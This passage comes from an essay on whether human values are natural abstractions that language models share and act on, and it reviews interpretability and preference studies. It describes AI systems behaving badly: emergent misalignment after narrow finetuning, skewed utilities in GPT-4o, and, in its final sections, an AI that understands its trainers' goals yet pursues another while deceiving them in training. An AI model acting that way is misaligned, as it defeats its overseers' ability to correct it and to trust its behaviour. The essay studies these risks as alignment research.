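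Wentworth's 10–20% is his probability that the hypothesis fails broadly, so we can't use it to estimate how likely an AI is to share our concept of values. His median view was that an AI could translate "the bulk of human concepts" into its own, but Yudkowsky could be wrong about most concepts and still be right about values. Yudkowsky also guessed that more of their disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give an AI any goal its builders choose. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he didn't expect such training to work reliably either.

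### Applying the two conditions to values

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent by two conditions, which make it possible to ask more precisely what minds could agree on. The argument below extends their definition to values, and they have not made this argument themselves.

Suppose the world has two equally large countries. In one, 40% of people think eating meat is wrong, and in the other 5% do. If we ask 10,000 people chosen at random from the whole world, about 22.5% will say it is wrong, give or take a percentage point. A second random group will give almost the same figure, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds too, because once we know the world figure, the first group's answers barely help us predict the second's. The world figure is therefore an approximate natural latent for answers to this question.

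If each country is one part instead, neither country's figure can be worked out from the other's answers, so neither the 40% nor the 5% meets the redundancy condition. Only what the countries have in common, such as a dislike of pain or a special concern for one's own children, can be worked out from either country's answers. Each country's figure is still a natural latent for random groups within that country, so an AI could have natural concepts of what people value worldwide and in each country. But it couldn't determine from these concepts whether to follow the 40%, the 5%, or an average that describes neither country.

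We can also apply the conditions to one person, treating her behaviour in each month as a part. Her values may show up in every month, which would satisfy the redundancy condition. But her accent, her habits and her mistaken beliefs show up every month too. If we knew only her values, her behaviour in one month would still help us predict the next, because she would keep taking the same bus. Her values alone therefore fail the mediation condition. A variable that passed would have to include everything else about her that stays the same, and we couldn't use the conditions to tell which part of it is her values.

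## Do language models share a concept of human values, and does it guide what they do?

Wentworth considers it an empirical question which value concepts are natural abstractions, and experiments on language models now offer some evidence. They address three separate questions: whether a model has a simple embedding of a value concept, whether different models have the same concept, and whether the concept influences what a model does. For example, a model could have a simple embedding of justice that no other model shares and that has no influence on what the model does.

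### Moral concepts inside a model

A language model's activity at each stage of processing is a list of a few thousand numbers. If a concept corresponds to one direction in this activity, a weighted sum of the numbers measures how strongly the concept applies.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) looked for such a direction for moral goodness. They averaged a model's activity over 48 sentences about good actions and over 48 about bad ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction. They used it to score 464 other scenarios that people had already rated, and the scores correlated with those ratings.

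However, many models confused moral goodness with other kinds of goodness. The researchers wrote 17 actions in four versions each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. It rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. When it rated the economic value of objects mentioned in passing, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, its ratings correlated much more strongly with the morality of the sentence (0.73) than with the object's price (0.24).

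The confusion was mostly one-way, since the same model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's and hardly at all with grammar. This is encouraging, but the actions included ones that hardly anyone disagrees about, such as donating a kidney to a stranger and selling counterfeit cancer drugs.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looks for finer distinctions in three open models. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate detector for each concern and compared the directions the detectors used. The six directions would coincide if the models had only a general sense that something was moral, and would be at right angles if the concerns were unrelated. The average angle was about 75 degrees, versus 89 for a matched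 set of non-moral concepts, so the models seem to have six distinct moral concepts with something in common.

The study also used 300 dilemmas that set two of these concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony. The direction for a dilemma depended partly on the directions for its two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the models represent the tension rather than a ready-made verdict. If so, we couldn't learn how people weigh care against authority just by finding both concepts inside a model. The evidence is weak, though, because each detector had more than 2,000 adjustable numbers but was trained on only 64 sentences.

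### Do different models agree?

The best-known evidence that models agree is about physical things. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then counted how many of those images' captions were also among the ten that a language model represented as most similar to the original image's caption. The better the language model, the more matches they found.

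Later tests support a weaker claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because researchers compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. After the paper measured the effect of chance by shuffling the pairs and corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed to some extent about which items were neighbours.

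Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with more images. With 1,024 images, a vision model and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, the average fell to 0.08. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not finer structure.

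Language and vision models agree more when the captions are clean and detailed. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that with such captions the two kinds of model shared more than three neighbours out of ten, and that more capable language models again agreed more with vision models. But two models of the same kind shared about five. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argued in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that larger models won't close this gap, because it comes from the data.

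These results are weaker evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis than against the Platonic one, because he expects minds to share summaries such as "tree", not to agree about which two photographs of trees are most alike. But values may require finer agreement. Two models could both have a broad category of fairness and still disagree about whether the better fisher should get 62 fish or 65.

The closest equivalent for values comes from *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026). They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its AI models should behave. For each value, they measured how a model's activity differed between responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it. They ranked all 2,145 pairs of values by how similar these differences were. The rankings from eight versions of four Olmo and Qwen models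 had an average correlation of 0.84. Some of these comparisons were between versions of the same model, but the correlation was 0.90 between a small Olmo and a small Qwen that had received the same kind of training.

So these models largely agree about which values go together, though not necessarily about how much each one matters.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The utilities of more capable models were more alike. Simple detectors could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and were more accurate in larger models.

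However, these utilities describe a model's own choices, which can differ from its concept of what people value. For example, the utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model could presumably have predicted that most people would object.

### Agreement about the world or about human text

All these models learned from human data, much of it the same. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspected that this was why the models' utilities were converging. Language models also agree that a fork goes to the left of the plate, but that doesn't mean every intelligent mind would put it there.

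Comparing language models with vision models doesn't remove the problem, because both learn from data that people have selected according to their interests. People decide what to photograph and how to frame it, and ordinary cameras record the light that human eyes can see. Adding data such as satellite images and protein structures would broaden what a model learns from, but people chose what to measure there too. A model that learned only from simulations of quantum mechanics might form concepts that humans don't have.

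This confound affects trees and values differently. An AI could in principle learn about trees from a forest without any help from people, but it can't learn what people value without data about them. Using human data therefore doesn't count against the modest claim that human values are natural in an environment full of humans. However, models may agree only about what people say they value, since that is what text mostly records.

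Models' moral judgments may also depend on the language of the text. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared judgments in six languages and found little evidence of a shared value structure. Care, which psychologists often treat as a nearly universal concern, didn't significantly predict the models' decisions in any of the six. The questionnaire may be a poor measure of what a model represents, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models use one concept of human values in every language.

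A better test would compare models trained on different kinds of data. One model could learn from text, and another from wordless records of what people buy, how they spend their time and whom they help. Researchers could then look for a value variable that both models had formed, and check whether it predicted choices in cases where people's words and actions differ. Because only one model would have learned from text, shared text couldn't explain a success.

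Such a test should include trade-offs, such as how much pay people give up to spend time with their children, as well as verdicts on atrocities. Researchers should also follow people who move house or change jobs, since their bus route will change but most of their values probably won't. As a control, researchers could measure how well the models agree about arbitrary conventions such as table manners. If the models agreed about those just as well, we would learn little from their agreement about values.

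### Do the representations affect behaviour?

A model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples may start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. On prompts outside these subjects, the copies gave misaligned answers 27–35% of the time.

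The researchers then ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between words, by how much they contributed to the misaligned direction in each copy. Three of the top five were the same in all three copies. When the researchers replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical copy, from 51% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. Replacing random heads had much less effect.

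So an internal representation can influence behaviour, and training on a narrow subject can change something much broader. But the copies came from the same model, so the overlap is less surprising, and the replacement test used only nine prompts. A general tendency to give harmful answers is also much cruder than a concept of human values.

Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured how well the models then adhered to other values. The similarity of two values inside a model predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.45, compared with a maximum of about 0.89 for a perfect measure of similarity. The similarity of the values' written descriptions predicted almost nothing (0.05). A developer therefore can't tell from a value's name what else a model will learn with it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made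 them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

A model can also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94% of the others. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time.

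*Value Leakage* (2026) counted how many times models tried to send money when told to use a tool that always returned an error. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others, and they tended to try more for those they said they liked. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because paying the recipient was the task itself, whereas in their experiment the outcome was a side effect of good writing. They also found that models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so a side effect can matter if it is bad enough.

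A model's preferences also depend on its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one, or four for one. Relying on a model to weigh the oak against the road would be risky if its answer depended on whether it was writing a letter or a news report.

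### Which concept would training pick?

Even if a model has a simple embedding of human values, it will have many similar concepts too. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, has objected that there are too many natural abstractions near "human values" for us to know which one training will pick. A model that predicts people well might represent what they value, what they say they value, what their community approves of and what makes them smile. These usually coincide in ordinary life, but a powerful AI could make people smile in ways they would hate.

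One commenter on Wentworth's 2020 essay thought that a concept of what people say would usually fit the training feedback best, because the feedback consists of what people say. There would be one such concept for each group of people, which makes it more likely that one of them would fit better than the concept of human values.

DragonGod, a LessWrong user, replied to Steiner that some abstractions are more natural than others. In DragonGod's view, a concept is more natural if more learning algorithms, especially efficient ones, favour it and if its embedding is simpler. But DragonGod guessed that the most natural concept in this area would be a compact summary of the values we would want an AI to pursue, rather than the values themselves. A reader answered that this seemed to concede Steiner's point, and the reader was right if the summary leaves out anything important.

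Naturalness might matter most when feedback is scarce. Suppose a learner picks the concept with the shortest total description, which includes the bits needed to specify the concept and to list the training labels it gets wrong. If "what people value" takes 10 fewer bits to specify than "what raters approve of", but raters approve of the wrong thing 5% of the time, the choice depends on the number of labels. With 20 labels, the values concept gets about one wrong. Specifying which one takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, less than the 10 saved, so the learner picks human values. With 1,000 labels, the values concept gets about 50 wrong, and listing them takes about 280 bits, so the learner picks the raters' approval. Real training is messier, but collecting more feedback of the same quality could make the outcome worse.

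Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, responded to Wentworth's essay by proposing "being helpful" as the target instead of human values. He agreed that neural networks would learn a lot about what people care about. But he doubted that human values are defined well enough to guide an AI far into the future, since moral philosophers disagree so much about unusual situations. An AI that pursued our current values while the world changed might serve us less and less well. Shah thought that being helpful was also a natural abstraction, and that an AI pursuing it would be more likely to stay beneficial.

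A helpful AI could ask the neighbours about the oak when the question came up, and ask again if they changed their minds. Zhou and Ackerman's results give this idea some support. Urging models to do well improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, while offering them outcomes they ranked highly improved it in none. But a helpful AI would still have to choose which neighbour to help, and training could instead produce an AI that aims at the nearby concept of "seeming helpful".

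### From knowing to wanting

A model may understand human values but use that understanding only to make predictions. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that natural abstractions should make an AI less likely to end up with a rough approximation of the goal its trainers intended. If the intended goal is a natural abstraction, most systems that predict well will have a basically correct concept of it.

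Another commenter replied that this doesn't rule out deception. An AI could have the correct concept in its model of the world, pursue some other goal, and behave well in training because it understands what its trainers want. The commenter thought natural abstractions might even make deception more likely, because the AI would have an accurate concept of the trainers' goal whether or not it adopted it.

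For example, an AI that wanted paperclips might know exactly what its builders intended and still compare plans by the number of paperclips they produced. Tests of moral knowledge can't rule this out, because such an AI could give moral ratings that closely matched ours.

Wentworth doesn't rely on ordinary training to give an AI the right goal. When a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* asked what he hoped would work instead, he gave "Retargeting The Search" as an example. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the idea as finding the parts of an AI that work like a utility function and replacing them with the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has. In the paperclip example, developers would leave the AI's planning alone but make it score plans by the user's values instead of by paperclips, so that it would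 serve people using knowledge it could otherwise have used to deceive them.

This requires a part of the AI that scores plans and that developers can find and replace. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that an AI's goals need not exist as explicit objects in its parameters. Haseeb and Tahir's experiment is a modest precedent, since they changed a model's behaviour by replacing the output of a few components. But they restored the original model's activity instead of installing a new goal, and 11–23% of the answers were still misaligned. Wentworth also expects one more advance on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models, before AI becomes powerful enough to take off. Nobody can yet check whether systems built after that advance would have such a part.
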